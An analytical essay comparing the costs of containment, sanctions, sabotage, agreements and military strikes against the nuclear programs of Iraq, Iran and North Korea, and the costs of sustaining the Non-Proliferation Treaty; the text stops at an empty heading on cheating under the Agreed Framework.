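The cost estimates for the war cover seven scenarios that matched the range of opinion before the invasion. The cheapest, at $106 billion, had two months of major combat and a small occupation that ended within three years. In the most expensive, at $872 billion, a dangerous new regime emerged after a ten-year occupation and the United States had to return to containment. The size and length of the occupation explained most of the difference in cost.

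By January 2006 they expected the war to cost between $410 billion and $630 billion, and they thought containment might well have cost as much. This comparison was too favorable to the war. American troops stayed until December 2011, by which time Congress had appropriated about $800 billion. That total overstates the cost by the paper's measure because it is not discounted or adjusted for inflation, but it also leaves out soldiers' basic pay and most of the lifetime care of the wounded. The war's true cost was probably at or above the top of the 2006 forecast, and more than twice the basic cost of containment.

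Containment costs as much as the war only under pessimistic assumptions, and the invasion weakened much of the case for those by showing that Iraq had no large stock of banned weapons. A war against a nuclear-armed Saddam was therefore much less likely than Pollack had feared. A government deciding in early 2003 did not know this, but it could have seen that the known costs favoured containment unless the occupation was short, and that the argument for war rested on risks nobody could measure.

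The paper compares two kinds of coercion but does not consider a negotiated agreement. Under its assumptions, an agreement that let Washington bring home half the force would have been worth nearly $150 billion, minus the cost of inspections and whatever Iraq received.

### What Iraqis paid

Sanctions also cost Iraq about $150 billion in oil revenue between 1991 and 2002, according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Davis and colleagues cite. That is $12.5 billion a year, not far below what the United States was spending on its forces. Nordhaus also found that Iraq's output per head fell from around $9,000 in 1979 to at most $1,200 in 2001, though the war with Iran, the bombing of 1991 and Saddam's spending on his army and palaces all contributed.

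The number of people the sanctions killed is much less certain. Critics often spoke of a million deaths. *Sanctions on Iraq*, an essay written after the September 2001 attacks, traces that number to the Iraqi government, though people often attributed it to United Nations research. The public health researcher Richard Garfield estimated at least 106,000, and more likely 227,000, excess deaths among children under five between August 1991 and March 1998. He later raised the more likely figure to 350,000 to cover the years up to 2002, and he attributed about a quarter of the deaths mainly to the Gulf War. In a letter in The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq*, a reader objected that the 350,000 left out older children, the elderly and sick adults who died for lack of medicine.

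Household surveys after the invasion cast doubt on all of these numbers, because they found no comparable surge in child deaths during the 1990s. The surveys also weaken one of the paper's main arguments for war. Davis and colleagues assumed that containment would keep causing 10,000 to 30,000 early deaths a year, a discounted total of 200,000 to 600,000, which was more than they expected a war to cause. They named a large civil war as the strongest reason to doubt that comparison, and Cowen was already writing about such a war when he discussed the paper.

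Some of the hardship was avoidable without lifting the weapons controls. The United Nations eventually let Iraq sell oil under supervision and spend the proceeds on food and other necessities. *'Oil for Food' Worked* (Dobbins, 2004) argues that the program fed Iraqis and still kept Saddam from rebuilding his forces, despite the corruption that later made it notorious.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

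Containment had worked better than almost anyone realised. In September 2002, even Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst who preferred containment to war, wrote that Saddam had chemical weapons "in abundance". After the invasion, Lopez and Cortright (2004) concluded that containment had helped destroy Saddam's war machine and his capacity to produce banned weapons.

Iraq had used its good standing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to hide a bomb program for a decade, so its denials were hardly credible and a clean inspection could not reassure anyone very much. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a hidden program if there is one, and never raise a false alarm. Someone who starts out putting the chance of a program at 50% will still put it at 17% after the inspectors find nothing, and someone who starts at 80%, because of what Iraq did in the 1980s, will still put it at 44%.

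In 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed many banned weapons without inspectors present, so it could not later show how many there had been or that all of them were gone. Inspections later stopped for four years, during which Iraq could have resumed making them. Its scientists also still had their knowledge, which inspections could not remove.

Full openness had its own dangers for Saddam. As with the Baruch Plan, inspections could have revealed targets, and American aircraft were already bombing his air defences. Proof that he was weak might also have tempted Iran, with which he had fought an eight-year war, to attack. And he had little reason to think that proving he had disarmed would bring relief. The Security Council had promised to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its conditions, but in 1998 Congress made it American policy to support removing his government.

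## Sabotage, sanctions, a deal and two bombing campaigns in Iran

In August 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the next 24 years, the United States and Israel used sabotage, assassination, sanctions, an agreement and bombing against Iran's nuclear program. Iran says the program is peaceful. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped a secret weapons program in 2003, and in March 2025 they still judged that it was not building a bomb.

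The argument was mostly about how quickly Iran could build a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, power reactors usually need 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. One bomb needs about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which takes about 4,800 units to make from natural uranium. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little under one unit a year. Breakout time, the usual measure of speed, is how long a state would need to make its first 25 kg. Turning that material into a working weapon could take several months to two years more.

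### Stuxnet and the first assassinations

Journalists have traced Stuxnet, a computer worm, to the American and Israeli governments, though neither has admitted making it. The worm took over the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz. While the operators saw normal readings, it drove the rotors from their usual 1,064 cycles a second to 1,410, close to the speed at which they break, and weeks later slowed them almost to a stop.

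David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, counted 4,920 machines enriching uranium in mid-2009, 3,772 early in 2010 and 4,816 that November. So Iran had restored most of the lost machines within a year, and it produced more enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009. Obama administration officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. They may have been counting expansion that Iran would otherwise have carried out, but a delay of about a year fits the inspectors' figures better.

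The budget for Stuxnet is secret, and it would not include the damage from the cyberattacks that followed. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American prosecutors also charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks from 2011 to 2013 on 46 companies, mostly banks. Inspectors kept their access to Natanz, and their cameras recorded workers carrying out the broken centrifuges. This let outsiders check what Stuxnet had achieved, which was much harder to do after later attacks on Iran's nuclear program.

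Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers. Iran blamed Israel. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived a bomb attached to his car, was running the country's atomic energy organisation within three months of the attack. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much the killings delayed the nuclear program. It employed thousands of people, and its stock of centrifuges roughly doubled between 2010 and 2013.

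### Sanctions

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on the program in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges. The most painful measures came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for it. Iranian oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to little more than 1 million. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, said in 2015 that the sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in revenue and left its economy 15 to 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

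The American government spent very little on this, because most of the cost fell on Iranians. But Iran kept installing centrifuges. By late 2013 it had about 19,000, and its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, had fallen to two or three months. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but not the workshops that made the centrifuges.

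Sanctions did give Iran a reason to bargain, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to obtain relief from them. Washington, which had long demanded that Iran give up enrichment entirely, had also indicated in secret talks in Oman that it could accept a small program. Both the pressure and this concession contributed to the agreement that followed.

### The 2015 agreement

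Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

| | Before | Under the agreement | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20% (until January 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
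| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | yes | none | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | about 12 months | at least 10 years |

The 12-month breakout time follows roughly from the number of centrifuges. At a little under one unit each, 5,060 IR-1s do about 4,500 units a year, and a bomb's worth of material takes about 4,800. The official calculations also accounted for the possibility that Iran would draw on its permitted stock or reinstall old machines, but they gave about the same result.

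Inspectors could visit Natanz daily. They could monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore for 25. If Iran kept them out of a suspicious site, a commission could require it to let them in within 24 days. The IAEA estimated that this would cost the agency €9.2 million (about $10 million) a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of paying that forever is about $200 million.

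The agreement also got around the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946. If one of the powers complained of a serious Iranian breach, the Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would bring them back. Iran had much weaker protection against an American breach, because all it could do was stop honoring its own commitments.

Sanctions relief began in January 2016. Iran regained access to more than $100 billion held abroad, though Lew thought debts and other commitments left it little more than $50 billion to spend. Its oil exports soon recovered. Almost none of the money came from American taxpayers, because it already belonged to Iran, but the United States took the risk that Iran would use it to do harm.

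### Expiry dates and released funds

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and most Republicans in Congress argued that the limits would end too soon. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal. An Iranian government could comply fully, grow richer from oil and have a large, legal enrichment industry in 2031.

Supporters replied that Iran's promise never to build a weapon had no expiry date, and that 15 years was far longer than bombing was likely to gain. The value of such a delay is easy to work out. If an Iranian bomb would cost *L*, putting it off by *n* years at a discount rate *r* saves

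*L* × [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

At 5%, a 15-year delay saves 52% of the loss and a two-year delay saves 9%. (This treats the bomb as certain in the end. A delay is worth more if the government may change or lose interest in the meantime.)

The other main objection was that Iran would spend its new income on missiles and on allied militias in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, and the agreement restricted neither. John Kerry, the secretary of state who negotiated it, conceded in January 2016 that some of the money would reach Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Supporters answered that Iran had armed its allies throughout the years of sanctions, and that this cost little compared with its oil income. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2017 that most of the money had gone to economic development and infrastructure.

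The critics were probably right that sanctions relief made Iran's regional policy somewhat easier to pay for. Their point about expiry dates was a good reason to seek a longer agreement, but not to leave the existing one, since the limits would then lapse more than ten years early.

### Withdrawal and escalation

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019. Its oil exports collapsed, then recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day as China bought more, so the pressure weakened with time.

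Sabotage resumed as well. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons work before 2003. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and an end to the wider inspections. An explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, a level it had never reached. Iran presented these steps as answers to the attacks, though it might have taken them anyway to gain leverage over the new Biden administration.

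Iran's move to 60% enrichment mattered much more than the damage at Natanz. Uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Making enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from it takes about 56 units of enrichment work, instead of 4,800 from natural uranium, so the 5,060 basic centrifuges that would once have needed a year could now do it in four or five days. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, enough for ten bombs at about 44 kg each.

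### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. It bombed nuclear sites and missile forces and killed commanders and at least a dozen scientists, including Abbasi. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran stored much of its enriched uranium. The fighting stopped two days later, after killing more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, estimated the American cost at a little over $2 billion.

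Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Nobody could check these claims, because Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Iran had told the IAEA that month about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and they have still not seen it.

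### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a far larger scale. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil had passed.

According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the United States and Iran reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them until 17 August to reach agreement on the nuclear program and sanctions. The truce broke down well before the deadline. World Oil's *Hormuz shipping grinds to near halt amid renewed U.S.-Iran strikes* (2026) described new attacks by both sides in early July, and the United States began blockading Iranian ports on 14 July. Saul, Stewart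 and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* that the United States announced in August that it could maintain the blockade indefinitely.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made the most detailed estimate of the military cost while the June truce still seemed to be holding. Its paper *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the added cost to the Defense Department at about $40 billion (range $34 billion to $42 billion). Munitions account for $26.1 billion, damage to bases for $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion, and lost or damaged equipment for $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The first days were the most expensive because American forces relied on long-range missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2.6 million, but once aircraft can fly safely overhead, a $100,000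 guided bomb can do the same job. CSIS's figure is low compared with that of Davis and colleagues, who counted the full cost of the forces around Iraq, because CSIS left out wages and running costs already in the budget.

The cost kept rising after June. *Iran War Has Cost U.S. Nearly $40 Billion and Fueled Inflation* (Popli, 2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $38 billion up to 1 August and a further $2 billion to $3 billion for each month of conflict. By 13 November the Pentagon's figure was $48.3 billion, excluding damage to bases, according to *Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (Israel National News, 2026). The acting navy secretary confirmed that the blockade alone cost about $32.5 million a day, so eight hours of it cost about as much as a year of inspections under the 2015 agreement.

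The war cost American households more than it cost the Pentagon. *The Pentagon said Iran War costs $29 billion* (Munis, 2026) compares the official figure with a June estimate by the research firm Moody's Analytics, which put the cost to taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more. Fortune's *The Iran war has cost the average U.S. household* (2026) gives Moody's October estimate of almost $2,000 per household, including $1,100 for energy, $540 for higher interest rates and $360 for the military. By 7 December the estimate was about $2,340, according to *Moody's оценило потери домохозяйств США из-за конфликта с Ираном* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Interfax. The last two totals in the table are these household figures multiplied by about 133 million households.

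| Estimate | Covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, to June | Added cost to the Defense Department | $40 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office, to 1 August | Direct cost of the war | $38 billion |
| Pentagon, to 13 November | Operations and replacement of equipment and munitions | $48.3 billion |
| Moody's, to June | Taxpayers and consumers | $132 billion |
| Moody's, to October | Energy, interest rates and military | about $265 billion |
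| Moody's, to December | All household costs | about $310 billion |

Bilmes expects the total to pass $1 trillion, largely because she thinks the war will lead Congress to approve bigger defence budgets for years. Her figure is therefore more a forecast about Congress than a cost of fighting Iran. None of these totals includes the war's effect on American readiness for other conflicts. In the first seven weeks, American forces used about half of their stock of one advanced type of missile interceptor and almost half of another. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the shortage could weaken the American response to another major conflict, so suppressing one country may have made the United States less able to deter others.

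Estimates of the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz vary widely. An Iranian naval commander said in December that traffic had dropped from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day. Satellite tracking recorded an average of 0.6 tankers a day in the week to 11 October, compared with 40.4 before the war. But many ships now sail with their transponders off, and others move under naval escort or transfer oil at sea. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites a shipping analyst's estimate that oil flows from the Gulf, excluding Iran's, were at 81% of their prewar level in September, and another estimate that crude exports through the strait were about 40% below normal in early October. Oil exports therefore fell much less than the ship counts did. The loss still raised the price of American petrol from $2.98 to $4.33 a gallon by mid-October. The Institute for Economics and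 Peace estimated in the first half of the year that the war had cut world output by about 0.6%.

By the June truce, the war had killed 13 Americans, around 40 people in Israel and at least 30 in the Gulf states, according to CSIS. Iran had reportedly lost 1,700 civilians, and Lebanon had probably suffered many civilian casualties. These counts exclude deaths since July.

### Which costs belong to the nuclear aim

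Trump has called stopping an Iranian bomb one of the major reasons for the war, but he had others. On 2 January he warned that the United States would come to the rescue of Iranian protesters if the government kept attacking them, and American forces began moving to the region soon afterwards. During the main campaign, American forces fired 13,629 munitions at more than 13,000 targets, only a small share of which can have been nuclear sites. Killing the country's leadership also had purposes well beyond delaying enrichment. Since July, much of the spending has gone to a contest over the Strait of Hormuz, which was open until the war began.

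There is no correct way to divide a cost between aims that share it. If the nuclear program alone would have led Washington to fight, the whole cost of the war counts as the cost of suppressing the program, including higher fuel prices, because Iran would still have retaliated. Quoting the full cost of the war as the cost of stopping the program assumes this case. If Washington would have gone to war over the protests or the regime anyway, only the extra missions against nuclear sites count, and those might have cost about as much as the strikes of June 2025. The nuclear program's share probably lies between $2 billion and $310 billion, a range too wide to settle much.

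### What is left of the program

The two campaigns did heavy damage. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025. *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any damaged facility.

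But nobody outside Iran can say where the 440.9 kg of uranium is. The IAEA believes that Iran keeps much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in November it reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that the agency also admitted it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Another site, deep under Pickaxe Mountain, caused alarm in September. IAEA inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting.

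This makes Grossi's finding less reassuring. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a bombed hall at Natanz, but Iran no longer needs a plant of that size. An IR-6, one of its better centrifuges, does about five units of enrichment work a year, so 170 of them hidden in a tunnel could enrich 44 kg of the missing uranium into enough for one bomb in under a month. Inspectors have not monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021, so they do not know how many such centrifuges Iran has in storage.

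Experts quoted in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) concluded in August that the war might have slowed the program but had not stopped it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said the capability was "largely still there". Her assessment is fair for the uranium but understates the loss of plants and experienced people.

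### The best case for the strikes

The case for the strikes is strongest when it starts from 2025, when the agreement had been dead for years. In May of that year, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough material for a first bomb. Talks were under way, but Iran insisted on continuing to enrich uranium. It has since gone almost 18 months without a known working enrichment plant and, as far as outsiders can tell, without a bomb. If Iran tried to recover the uranium, it would risk detection and another attack, which its air defences could not prevent. Iran may be acquiescing out of fear. Trump said in November that he was "totally convinced" of the need for the strikes and would order them again.

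Under the formula for delay, the result in this case depends heavily on which costs one counts. Suppose an Iranian bomb would cost the United States $1 trillion and Iran would otherwise have built one at once. At a 5% discount rate, the June 2025 strikes were worth their cost if they delayed the bomb by about two weeks. A delay of ten months, which is quite plausible, would offset the $40 billion that the Pentagon had spent by June 2026. Offsetting the $310 billion that Americans have lost so far would take a delay of more than seven and a half years, and no official estimate has come close to that.

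These assumptions also favour the strikes. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb in 2025, and Khamenei, who had suspended the weapons program in 2003, is dead. His successors have seen their country bombed two years in a row while it had no nuclear weapon. If that has made them more likely to build one, the strikes may have shortened the delay. Judged on direct cost alone, the June 2025 strikes were a reasonable gamble, but they also drove out the inspectors and did not prevent a much more expensive war eight months later. The 2026 war is hard to defend on nuclear grounds unless Iran stays without a bomb well into the 2030s.

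### The terms now on offer

Fighting continues at a lower level, and talks have stalled. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that in July American intelligence analysts judged that strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position and that the two countries were stuck in an "indefinite limbo between peace and war". Trump said on 12 November that he did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had helped to negotiate the June memorandum, to domestic work. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks if Washington was serious. The next day he added, "There is no trust," according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

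Washington has a strong financial reason to settle. The blockade costs about $11.9 billion a year, and the present value of maintaining it indefinitely is $237 billion at a 5% discount rate, before counting any effect on fuel prices. But a new agreement would be harder to write than the old one. In 2015 Iran sent almost all its low-enriched uranium abroad, and its officials now refuse to do the same with the more dangerous stock. Even if they agreed, inspectors have not been able to verify that stock since June 2025. If Iran handed over 430 kg, the missing 11 kg, a quarter of what one bomb takes, might be under rubble or in another tunnel, and Iran might be unable to prove where it went even if it wanted to.

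## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea's exit from it

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Nearly all the others have promised not to build them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty is the largest case of states giving up a powerful weapon by agreement. North Korea joined it, accepted aid in exchange for freezing its nuclear program, then left and built an arsenal.

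### The bargain

The treaty has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, may keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, as *The Nuclear Club* describes, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards eliminating their own arsenals. The other members also benefit from inspections of their neighbours, since a state that would build a bomb only if its rival did can then safely hold back. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

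*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2017), found that states with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, even though some civil nuclear technology also helps to make bombs. The programs attract monitoring and can make those states more vulnerable to sanctions. Offering the technology therefore gives suppliers some leverage, though the Iranian case suggests that this is truer of power reactors than of enrichment plants.

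The nuclear states have given up less than their promise of disarmament implies. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment by a Stockholm research institute. Most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and SIPRI now expects the total to rise. In May the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, which SIPRI's director called "another blow to the grand bargain". Still, no member has left the treaty over disarmament, so the promise may matter less to members' consent than their speeches suggest.

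### Who pays for it

Inspection is cheap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million (about $200 million) to nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The verification money comes to less than €1 million per treaty member and would pay for about six days of the American blockade of Iran. At a 5% discount rate, paying it every year forever has a present value of $4 billion.

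Governments are reluctant to pay even this. They froze the IAEA's budget in cash terms for 2026. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained that the draft budget for 2027 repeats the freeze, which amounts to another cut of 3.8% in real terms. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published by APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of former officials and experts. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations.

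Congress gave the US Energy Department's nonproliferation programs about $2.6 billion in fiscal 2024. This overstates the cost of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the money also pays for disposing of surplus plutonium and preparing for nuclear terrorism.

American alliances are probably the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. Japan and South Korea could both build nuclear weapons, but have not done so partly because the United States has promised to defend them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon spent $20.9 billion on its presence in Japan and $13.4 billion in South Korea between 2016 and 2019. The combined spending averages about $8.6 billion a year, with a present value of $172 billion.

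How much of this spending counts as a cost of nonproliferation depends on why the troops are there. If Washington would keep them there anyway to deter an invasion, its allies' nuclear restraint costs almost nothing extra. If even a tenth of the spending is meant to keep Seoul and Tokyo from building bombs, that tenth is four times the cost of all the IAEA's inspections. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of nuclear scholarship, the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint of allies such as South Korea and West Germany came from the American promise to defend them and how much from the soldiers behind it. A promise that worked without soldiers would cost very little, but neither country ever had to rely on one.

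### Sanctions that Washington never had to impose

Most members of the treaty lacked the means to build a bomb and had no enemy that made one worth having, so they gave up little by joining. The treaty's effect depends on the few dozen members that could have built one, and the United States put heavy pressure on several of them.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Congress responded with laws that made sanctions against states seeking the bomb largely automatic. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tests what this achieved, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a record of American sanctions. It finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have not stopped programs already under way, but the threat of them has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting. Because the governments most vulnerable to sanctions never start, Washington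 ends up imposing them on isolated governments that have already decided to endure them.

Studying only the sanctions that Washington imposed makes sanctions look much less effective than they are. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to start a program. The threat of sanctions deters 16 of them, and imposing sanctions stops one of the remaining four. Such a study would count one success in four, although the policy prevented or ended 17 of the 20 possible programs.

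The timing of nuclear weapons programs supports Miller. Nearly a dozen states began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work. In The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), Miller points out that the earlier group included American friends such as France, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the recent ones have all been hostile states such as Iran and Libya. But while American law changed in the 1970s, many more states also joined the treaty, and the Soviet Union restrained its allies too. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Coe objects that Miller's work neglects the Soviet role.

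### South Korea and Taiwan

President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that the rest would stay. He started a secret nuclear weapons program and arranged to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials held up the financing for a South Korean power reactor and made clear that the alliance was at risk. Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

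Stopping Taiwan's nuclear weapons program took longer. Taiwan had begun the program after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and in 1976 it promised Washington that it would not extract plutonium. The next year, American officials made it shut down its research reactor temporarily and dismantle laboratory equipment. Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, and Washington had the reactor closed permanently.

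Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan and Pakistan to show that a threat of sanctions can halt a nuclear program already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. The Taiwanese case also shows that a program halted this way may have to be halted again.

Neither consent nor suppression describes these cases well. In return for their restraint, both governments kept valuable American protection that they already had. The threat cost Washington almost nothing, because both gave in. But Washington did pay for the protection that had made them dependent, and this method works only on a state that needs a protector. South Korea still needs one, though about three in four South Koreans told pollsters in 2025 that they wanted their country to have its own bomb. In August 2026 its defence minister reaffirmed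 that it had no plan to build one, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

### Superpower collusion

Each superpower had a reason not to restrain its allies alone. If the United States forced South Korea to give up the bomb while the Soviet Union let its own allies build one, the United States would be worse off. Coe and Vaynman argue in their 2015 paper that the treaty worked because the two superpowers colluded, sharing the burden of enforcement and not exploiting each other's restraint. Both pressed and paid client states to sign. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from the United States and others stopped the test.

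The arrangement depended on most states complying voluntarily, since 25 containment efforts like the one against Iraq would have cost the entire American defence budget. Coe and Vaynman tested their account on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

Historians disagree more about why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated than about whether they did. Coe and Vaynman think both powers turned against proliferation after seeing how difficult France and China became once they had bombs. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the collection by Maddux and Macdonald, replies that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. He argues that the decisive change was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which forced both sides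 to stabilise their rivalry.

The disagreement affects how long we should expect the cooperation to last. If newly nuclear allies cause trouble for any great power, China should also want to stop its allies from getting nuclear weapons. If cooperation depended on two evenly matched rivals seeking a settlement, a new rivalry could end it. Recent events favour Nuti. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* finds that competition among the great powers is eroding the system. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American nonproliferation policy has been losing its effect. Feng (2026) reports in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has met North Korea's Kim Jong Un three times in about 15 months, and that neither government's summaries mentioned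 denuclearisation.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs.

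The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days and cost more than $61 billion. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and brought back an offer to freeze the program. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October.

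| Promise | What had happened by autumn 2002 |
|---|---|
| **North Korea:** freeze the small reactor, its used fuel and the plutonium plant | Done, with inspectors present throughout |
| **North Korea:** stop building two larger reactors | Done |
| **North Korea:** account fully for its past plutonium before key reactor parts arrived | Not done, though the parts were years away |
| **United States:** arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Workers had only begun to pour the foundations |
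| **United States:** supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Delivered, often late |
| **United States:** move towards normal political and economic relations | Some sanctions eased, mostly in 2000, but no embassies |

The United States spent about $400 million on the agreement between 1995 and 2002, or $50 million a year, most of it on oil. The two reactors had a budget of $4.6 billion. Their builders had spent about $1.5 billion when the project ended, nearly all of it from South Korea and Japan.

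In return, the agreement kept the fuel unloaded in 1994 out of the plutonium plant, and for eight years it idled a reactor that could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Together, these measures delayed about 13 bombs, at a cost of some $30 million each to the United States, or $150 million each including its allies' spending. Stopping work on two larger reactors mattered more, because they could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They decayed so badly during the freeze that North Korea never finished them. Any plausible estimate of the cost of war or containment is far higher than what the agreement cost.

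### Cheating and non-delivery

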